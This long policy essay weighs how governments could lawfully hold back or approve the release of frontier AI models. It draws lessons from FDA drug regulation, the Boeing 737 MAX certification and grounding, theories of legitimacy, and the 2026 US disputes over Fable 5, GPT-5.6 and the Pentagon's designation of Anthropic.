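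The hold also applied only to sales. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 reported as pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The FDA's count of such births in the United States is higher, at 17, probably because it includes women who got the drug abroad. Giving selected partners early access to an AI model could create the same gap if nobody supervises what they do with it.

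Congress unanimously changed the law in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was both safe and effective, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. They also needed the FDA's permission to test it on people and had to report serious side effects after launch. The FDA explains that the default changed as well, because a new drug now required an affirmative decision from the agency. Applications also grew longer, and Seidman notes that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

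### What the delay cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the amendments harmed patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Fitted to data from the 15 years up to 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

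Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. If companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. It barely fell, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs. According to Seidman's summary, he estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He estimated that the net loss equaled a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

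The estimate of waste is the most doubtful part. When the FDA re-examined the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective. That makes doctors' purchases look like poor evidence of a drug's worth. It doesn't refute Peltzman outright, because he concentrated on new chemical formulas and measured sales, and doctors may have bought little of the worst drugs. The FDA also told a Senate committee that the number of important new drugs had remained stable, though Peltzman replied that its list of important drugs was highly subjective. His article also leaves out safety, the reason for the public alarm in 1962.

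At the Senate hearings in 1973, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States. It suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the American alternative. Within about three years, its maker withdrew it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes. The American delay had therefore kept a useful drug from some patients while protecting others from eye damage.

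William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared individual drugs in the United States and Britain, persuaded the FDA more than Peltzman did. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one official who distrusted drug companies had been able to block them. The FDA had denied that American patients were missing out, but the head of its drug bureau retracted those denials in 1974.

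The amendments almost certainly reduced the number of new drugs, but it is much less clear that they left patients worse off. A long review does the most harm when the need is urgent. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Why officials prefer to wait

When an official approves a dangerous drug, journalists can find the people it harms. Patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner are harder to identify, and their families may never know that it existed. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that congressional hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

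This imbalance can weaken or reverse. By the early 1990s, organised patients, especially people with AIDS, were demanding faster access to drugs, and drug companies wanted the same. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard drugs. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. The US Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

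Officials who review AI models would probably be blamed less for refusing a model than for a disaster, at least before release, when nobody has used the model yet. Users are more likely to object when a released model is withdrawn, as the protests over Fable 5 showed, because they know what they have lost.

### Approvals just before a deadline

When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug remains barred from the market. But missing deadlines threatens the agency's fee income and reputation, so officials have a strong reason to finish on time.

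*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of 12 by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

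Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. They suspect that officials rushed the last steps, such as writing the warnings on the label and consulting outside experts.

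Other researchers have disputed the safety finding. After the FDA found errors in an earlier study by Carpenter, he published corrected figures showing severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he also accused the FDA of missing some warnings in its own records. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 study with corrected data and more controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Both sides had a position to defend, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also challenged the earlier study.

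Two independent studies support Carpenter. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* describes a study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, while drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than others. The faster reviews may have been of easier cases, but this result suggests that the danger comes from rushing at the end of a review rather than from a short review.

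Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush without any formal deadline. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals also peaked before the Lunar New Year. In the American and European data, drugs approved during these surges had more reported side effects, even after the researchers accounted for the disease and the type of review. They could not tell whether patients were worse off overall, because they could not measure the benefits of getting drugs sooner.

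The evidence that officials bunch their decisions before deadlines is strong, so an AI office with 30 days to decide should expect many approvals on day 29. The rush probably harms safety, but how much is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale. An AI office could similarly admit a model for use by a few partners on day 30 and examine it again before public release.

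### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approves an aircraft's design through type certification, in which the manufacturer and the agency agree which safety rules apply and how the company will prove it meets each one. The FAA then issues a production certificate, which Mark and Scher describe as permission to manufacture duplicates of the approved design. If the company later modifies the aircraft, it can apply for an amended certificate, and officials concentrate on what has changed.

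The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company pays them and controls their careers.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines plane on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

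During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail more than four times as far in one activation as first planned. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had gone to separate groups in fragments, and that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

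The House transportation committee's September 2020 report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

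Delegation therefore failed because some of the people doing the checks felt unable to object, and because the FAA lacked the knowledge to notice what they had missed. Making the checkers independent of the company would address only the first problem. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The same two risks apply when AI developers test their own models under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office can safely rely on their results only if its own staff can repeat the important tests and recognise when one is missing.

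### The grounding as a hold

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It relied on the reminder to keep the risk acceptable until the repair was ready, but the second crash came in March 2019.

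China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the European Union on March 12 and the United States on March 13. No regulator had finished investigating the second crash. The FAA acted on physical evidence from the crash site and satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. This evidence was enough for a hold, which could last until Boeing had found and repaired the fault.

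The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months. It required wiring changes, simulator training for pilots, and new software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could activate. European regulators reached their own decision in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023. The FAA had published its proposed repairs for comment in August 2020, whereas Commerce never published its evidence against Fable 5 or the conditions for restoring access.

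### How far the comparisons reach

| | Drug | Aircraft type | Frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can change after approval | Very little in the formula | The design, with further approval | The model itself, its safeguards and the tools that customers connect to it |
| What it is for | Particular illnesses | Flying within stated limits | Almost any task that uses a computer |
| What testers measure | An agreed outcome, such as survival | Compliance with detailed standards | Scores on many tests, with no agreed measure of danger |
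| Who may be harmed | Mostly patients | Mostly passengers and crew | Often people who never used it |

A drug trial is informative because patients later take the same substance that researchers tested. Even so, a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would meet the highest standards. A trial of a frontier model would be less informative, because the developer may update the model the following week and a customer may connect it to new tools. Aircraft are a closer comparison, since manufacturers modify them for decades. The history of MCAS suggests that an AI authority should examine how a change affects the whole system, and review the change again if the developer expands it.

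Approval for a particular use is also hard to apply to AI models. The FDA can approve a drug for one illness, but a model that helps a programmer repair software may also help a criminal attack it. An AI authority would lack aviation's long experience. Mark and Scher note that the FAA was created in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Investigations of many crashes since then have led to design rules, but AI testers have few comparable investigations to learn from.

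Peltzman's 5% to 10% cannot be applied to AI either. His method relied on buyers learning from experience and no longer paying for products that don't work. When a hacker uses a model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims are usually not the ones who bought access to it, so demand for the model does not reflect their losses. The case for review before release is stronger for dangers of this kind than it was for ineffective drugs.

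Both drugs and aircraft still needed supervision after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given early approval later needed new warnings or other safety measures, though the FDA withdrew only two for safety. In a study described by HealthDay, the first safety problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval. Developers often replace a frontier model long before that, so an AI authority would need reports of problems within days or weeks. It would also have to decide much faster than the FDA, whose standard review takes ten months, because closed models are only a few months ahead of open-weight ones.

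## When power over release is arbitrary and when it is legitimate

The FDA can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power, and a company that disagrees can go to court. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it stretched a law on exports, published no evidence and lifted the restriction before any judge had ruled on it. Companies therefore have much better reason to accept the FDA's authority than the Commerce Department's.

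A decision is legal if the law authorises it. It is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept the official's right to make it, even when they dislike the result. Whether it has good outcomes is a separate matter, since Commerce's order might have been illegal and still have prevented a serious attack. If a statute gave one minister unlimited discretion over every model, her decisions would be legal, but that alone would not make them legitimate. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

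### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even while the master doesn't interfere, because he could interfere whenever he liked. The slave has to keep the master in a good mood and hope that his heir is equally kind. Pettit therefore rejects the view that freedom is just the absence of interference. He calls the slave's condition domination, which means living under someone's arbitrary power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Power is arbitrary, on his account, if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects.

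A state can interfere with people without dominating them. A tax collector takes people's money, but he does not dominate them if the law fixes the amount, courts hear complaints and voters can replace the lawmakers. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies this idea to AI governance by testing whether the people affected can challenge, review and override a decision in practice. He rates the FDA's accountability for AI medical devices as strong, although the agency can withdraw a device from sale. He worries more about domination by sentencing software that only advises judges, because defendants cannot inspect or contest it. These are one author's ratings, but they suggest that a strong power can be less arbitrary than a weak one.

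Pettit's account also gives a reason not to leave every release to developers. If a company alone decides whether to release a model that could help hackers attack hospitals, those hospitals depend on the company's goodwill. A public authority can reduce this dependence, but then everyone depends on the authority's goodwill unless something controls it too.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. Joseph Raz gives a similar list in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977) but puts more weight on institutions, such as fair hearings and independent, accessible courts that can review what officials do. Fuller thought meeting his requirements had moral value in itself, while Raz compared the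 rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well.

Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, an essay on government by discretion, applies Fuller's list to the June letter and finds four failures: the letter singled out one company, gave no published reason, demanded the impossible and contradicted the executive order of ten days earlier. Some of these charges are too strong. Anthropic could comply by switching the models off for everyone, though this went far beyond what Commerce had demanded. The letter also did not clearly contradict the executive order, which had disclaimed only its own authority to create a licence. Raz would allow an order addressed to one company if it applied a general rule that the company could have known in advance. The rule about the risk of helping foreign military intelligence was public, but few developers could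 have predicted from it that using a hosted model would require a licence. The lack of published reasons is the clearest failure.

### A perfect official, a foolish rule and a secret test

Suppose the head of Barland's office always decides correctly which models to admit, but gives no reasons and answers to no one. Her decisions are legal if Barland's legislature gave her unlimited discretion, but they fail Pettit's test because nothing forces her to decide well, and Raz's because no court can review them.

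People lose something even if she is never wrong, because developers and the public cannot know that she will be right about the next model. Companies would also be wise to flatter her and avoid criticising her government. Harmonious Discourse recounts the philosopher John Locke's warning that good rulers pose another danger, because worse successors claim the same discretion as their right.

Permitland bans every model with more than a trillion parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to danger, so the law keeps harmless models off the market and lets small dangerous ones through. But it is general, public, clear and easy to obey, so it meets Fuller's criteria, and developers can plan around it while they campaign to change it. The officials who apply it are enforcing a bad rule, but they are not exercising arbitrary power. Pettit would add that people need a real chance of changing the rule.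 If the legislature would never reconsider it, the legislature's own power would look arbitrary.

Suppose an authority has a secret benchmark that identifies every dangerous model and never flags a harmless one. A developer whose model fails still wouldn't know what to fix, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the benchmark was accurate or the officials had favourites. The authority could partly solve this problem by publishing the abilities it tests for, the pass mark and the error rates, and by letting outside experts with security clearance check the benchmark. It could still keep the questions secret, just as driving examiners publish the skills they test without announcing every hazard on the route.

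### Executive power without a statute

The US Supreme Court has dealt with some of the dangers that Pettit and Fuller describe, though American judges do not apply either theory directly. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's will.

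In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) uses Jackson's opinion to argue that only Congress can create a mandatory review of AI models. He notes that Congress has held dozens, if not hundreds, of hearings on AI since 2022 and has chosen not to act. That inaction makes a presidential licensing scheme legally doubtful, but it may not put the president's power at its lowest ebb. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power before the steel seizure, whereas its failure to pass an AI bill is closer to silence.

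*Youngstown* would matter most if a president required licences without citing any law. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act, so a court would first ask how far that law reaches. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme for AI would need new legislation. Judges might be more lenient towards a single letter about military intelligence.

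The export law also exempts Commerce's decisions from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an official decision as arbitrary. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but these arguments are harder to win. Harmonious Discourse therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress deliberately closed the forum in which a company could contest the letter.

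### Licences for speech and pressure in private

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits licensing schemes more strictly. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked safeguards. The Court held that the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, that any restraint before a court decides must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

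How far *Freedman* applies to AI depends on which parts of a model count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which they see as instructions for a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that users create with a model, because it is the users' speech and others have a right to read it. The model would probably have no rights. An order that blocks access to a model would therefore affect its users' speech even if the weights were unprotected.

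The purpose of a review matters too. Judges are more lenient towards rules that apply regardless of what speech expresses, and may not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for them. A test of whether a model can break into a network might count as such a rule. A test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, so the government might have to show that its restriction was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. A test of a model's political opinions would be much harder to defend. These are predictions, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software in general or a language model's output is speech.

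Officials can also apply pressure without a licensing scheme. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then followed up. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court treated its system as unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let a gun-rights group proceed with its claim that a New York financial regulator had coerced insurers into cutting ties with the group because of its views. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to punish or suppress speech.

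The hold on GPT-5.6 resembles *Bantam Books* because the government made its request to OpenAI just after using a severe power against a competitor. Kessler's later remark that BIS had "tools at our disposal" would help OpenAI prove a threat. But OpenAI would also have to show that officials were restricting speech, and they seem to have been concerned about hacking.

Users would face another obstacle, because in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court turned away social media users who could not show that government pressure was likely to cause them further harm. People waiting for GPT-5.6 could more easily trace the delay to the government, because OpenAI attributed it to the government's request. But the delay ended within two weeks, so a court might see nothing left to decide.

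### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main evidence that officials may have retaliated against Anthropic comes from a dispute over military purchases. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

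Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and acted arbitrarily. She applied *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over contract terms involved no protected speech.

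The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the government was using them, but by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that it had none. Lin also thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, or kept negotiating after the designation. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. But the government had also barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security, and had barred the government's own contractors from unrelated business with the company.

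The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. It feared that the company could secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgements. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical military AI reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, because a military cannot plan an operation around a supplier's possible objections, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

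On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the other designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued that Hegseth first had to seek less intrusive measures and could simply have stopped buying Claude.

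MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws. Both courts could therefore be right about the laws before them, but their rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found retaliation against speech, while the appeals court concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the law or the Constitution, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech.

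Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described in the statute the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

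The designations limited who could use Claude for government work but did not stop Anthropic from releasing models to the public. They matter to the June order mainly as evidence of a possible motive. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order raised questions about whether the feud had played a part, and that the administration's allies denied it. Commerce's silence about its evidence makes the suspicion hard to dispel. But Amazon's findings gave officials a separate reason to act. Officials also lifted the order after 18 days and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Retaliation is a well-supported but contested explanation of the Pentagon's ban, and it remains unproven for the June order.

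### Nine conditions

The theories and court cases suggest nine conditions for a legitimate power over release, each of which guards against a particular abuse.

A legislature should create the power over release, so that officials cannot award it to themselves or claim it under a law written for another purpose, and so that the public has a way to take it back. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June executive order invokes no statute. The order's voluntary review did not need a statute, but compulsory licensing would.

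Officials should publish their criteria before they apply them, because otherwise they can adjust the standard to suit the applicant. After the disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Cato also opposes formal licensing but considers the informal version worse because companies cannot trace or dispute decisions.

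The law should limit the grounds for refusing a model to a few severe dangers, because a power meant to stop cyberattacks could otherwise be used to control opinions. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines an administration that first asks developers for safeguards against hacking and later asks them to explain why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel notes that Chinese regulators already withhold approval over ideology. The Center for American Progress has a similar concern and cites an existing executive order against "woke AI". Neither source gives an example of American officials making such a demand as a condition of release, but the demand would be hard to detect if the process were secret.

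Officials find it harder to invent a justification later if they give written reasons when they decide or soon afterwards. Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with Hegseth's and Trump's earlier public statements. Commerce's letter on Fable gave a court much less to examine.

Equal treatment means applying the same test to models with the same abilities, whoever made them. This guards against favouritism, which can also affect who gets early access. The Center for American Progress imagines officials letting the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election.

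Developers have already had unequal access to the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers generally took no part in the White House's August talks with large companies about its unpublished framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

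A smaller company that might train a covered model next year, or want early access as a trusted partner, cannot prepare for rules it has not seen, though officials may simply have consulted the companies whose models the framework would cover first. The executive order does not define "trusted partner", and Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming one. Just Security also argues that large developers may prefer official discretion to a statute because they are confident they can influence officials. Publishing the framework would remove much of this advantage without giving small companies a veto over it.

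Time limits stop officials from refusing a model by never deciding. An emergency hold should end on a fixed date unless officials renew it with new reasons. An official who needs more time would then have to say why, instead of rushing an approval on the last day.

The people who judge the evidence should be technically competent and should not lose their jobs for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Without such people, political leaders can present a preference as a safety finding, or rely too heavily on one company's warning about another. The Brennan Center warns that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the executive order's testing, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also reports that the investor David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, helped delay the order until the review period fell from 90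 days to 30. The shorter period may be better policy, but the episode shows how outsiders can shape a supposedly technical process.

A developer also needs an appeal that can succeed while the model is still worth releasing. The full rulings on the Pentagon's two designations came 171 and 200 days after Anthropic sued, which is longer than the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend one designation, describing the harm as "relatively contained" and financial, affecting one company during a military conflict. A judge who considers only lost revenue will rarely overrule a security official, so judges should also consider the harm to users.

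Finally, people abroad need a way to be heard, because otherwise a government can shift the burden of its caution onto people who cannot vote it out. The June order shifted that burden onto cyber defenders in partner countries. Foreigners cannot expect a veto over another country's security policy, and export controls are meant to treat them differently. But officials could consult allied governments, accept evidence from foreign users and, when the danger permits, give those users time to replace a model.

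### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials may object that meeting all nine conditions would make an authority too slow and too open to stop an attack. Harmonious Discourse condemns the June letter but takes seriously a version of this argument from Locke. He wrote that legislators cannot foresee every danger, so rulers must sometimes act without a law, as when they pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Frontier AI changes quickly, which makes general rules especially hard to write. Published evidence could also teach attackers how to repeat a jailbreak.

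Urgency can justify acting before explaining. An authority could hold a model at once, state the ground that day and give full reasons within a week. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before it could fully explain the crashes. Lin also allowed for urgency, but found that the Pentagon had shown none that would excuse denying Anthropic a chance to respond. Legislators can decide who may act, on what grounds and for how long without foreseeing the next danger.

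Secrecy is reasonable for test questions, intelligence sources and unrepaired flaws. It is much harder to justify concealing who decides, the permitted grounds, the deadline and how to appeal. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, preferably with a security-cleared lawyer who can challenge it for the developer. Even so, the developer may not learn everything alleged against its model, and the public has to trust the judge. If even naming the danger would help attackers, officials could announce the hold and publish the details after a repair.

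### China, the European Union and the United States compared

| Condition | China's filing | The EU's powers | US review and export controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority from a legislature | Partly: interim measures from regulators, but no AI law | Mostly: the AI Act, with doubts about blocking a first release | Doubtful: an order that cites no statute, and an export law of uncertain reach |
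| Published criteria | Mostly: public pass marks, but secret official tests | Partly: public duties, but a vague test for recalls | No: a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Limited grounds | No: they include political content | Mostly: breaches of the Act and the risks it covers | Partly: the review covers hacking, but export controls cover national security broadly |
| Reasons | No public reasons when a filing stalls | Yes | No: the June letter did not explain the need for the restriction |
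| Equal treatment | Doubtful: foreign companies reportedly face a harder process | Mostly: the same duties, but more trust for signatories of the Code | Doubtful: one developer received the letter, and large companies saw the framework first |
| Time limits | No: a filing can stay pending | Mostly: silence leaves a model on sale | Partly: 30 days for the review, but no end date in the letter |
| Independent technical judgement | No: the internet regulator controls the process | Partly: independent experts advise, but the Commission decides | Weak: government testers advise, but the commerce secretary controls exports |
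| Prompt appeal | Doubtful: a pending filing leaves little to appeal | Partly: courts can annul a recall, which normally applies in the meantime | Weak: no rights under the order, and limited review of export controls |
| Voice for people abroad | No formal role for foreign users | Partly: foreign developers can respond, but foreign users have no formal role | No formal role for foreign users |

The EU's written rules come closest to meeting the conditions. The EU has not yet restricted a frontier model, so nobody knows how well its safeguards would work in an emergency. China gives developers more precise pass marks than the United States does, but knowing exactly which political answers will fail does not free a company from political control.

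In the United States, the voluntary review has fairly narrow grounds and a deadline, while the export controls that forced Fable offline have neither. American companies do have protections outside these two schemes. Anthropic could publish its objections, members of Congress from both parties could demand the evidence, and a federal judge could rule against the president in a related dispute. These protections make official power less arbitrary in practice, but Fable's users still went 18 days without access.

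## Proposals for a lawful power to stop a release

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In September of that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Congress created neither body, and most proposals from 2026 would require no licence and let a developer release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop the release.

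The proposals differ widely on what happens once somebody finds a reason to stop a release. Suppose the developer of a fictional model called Heron plans to launch it publicly on Friday. On Thursday a government tester discovers that Heron can help criminals shut down hospital equipment, which could kill hundreds of patients, and that its safeguards don't prevent this. The developer disputes the result and wants to go ahead.

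### What state laws allow

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require disclosure, and none lets the state stop a release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the Illinois bill, which state lawmakers passed in spring 2026, as a measure for transparency and accountability. New York came closest to a ban with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that clause.

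California could penalise Heron's developer for lying in its transparency report or breaking its own published safety framework, but only afterwards. An honest report about a dangerous model might satisfy the law.

States are still adding to these laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two California laws that set up certification for independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors. These will help the state find competent testers but don't let anyone block a model. Florida goes further and is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, a state will have restricted a frontier developer without a licensing law.

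### Two proposals from developers

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces, with critical commentary, a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harms. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

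Heron's developer could therefore still launch it on Friday despite the tester's warning, but would have to disclose that warning. The disclosure might alarm customers or the company's board, and victims could later use it in court. Khan points out that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of releasing the model automatically. An extension would let testers confirm Thursday's result, but the developer could still launch when it ended. Khan also credits OpenAI's design with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its users.

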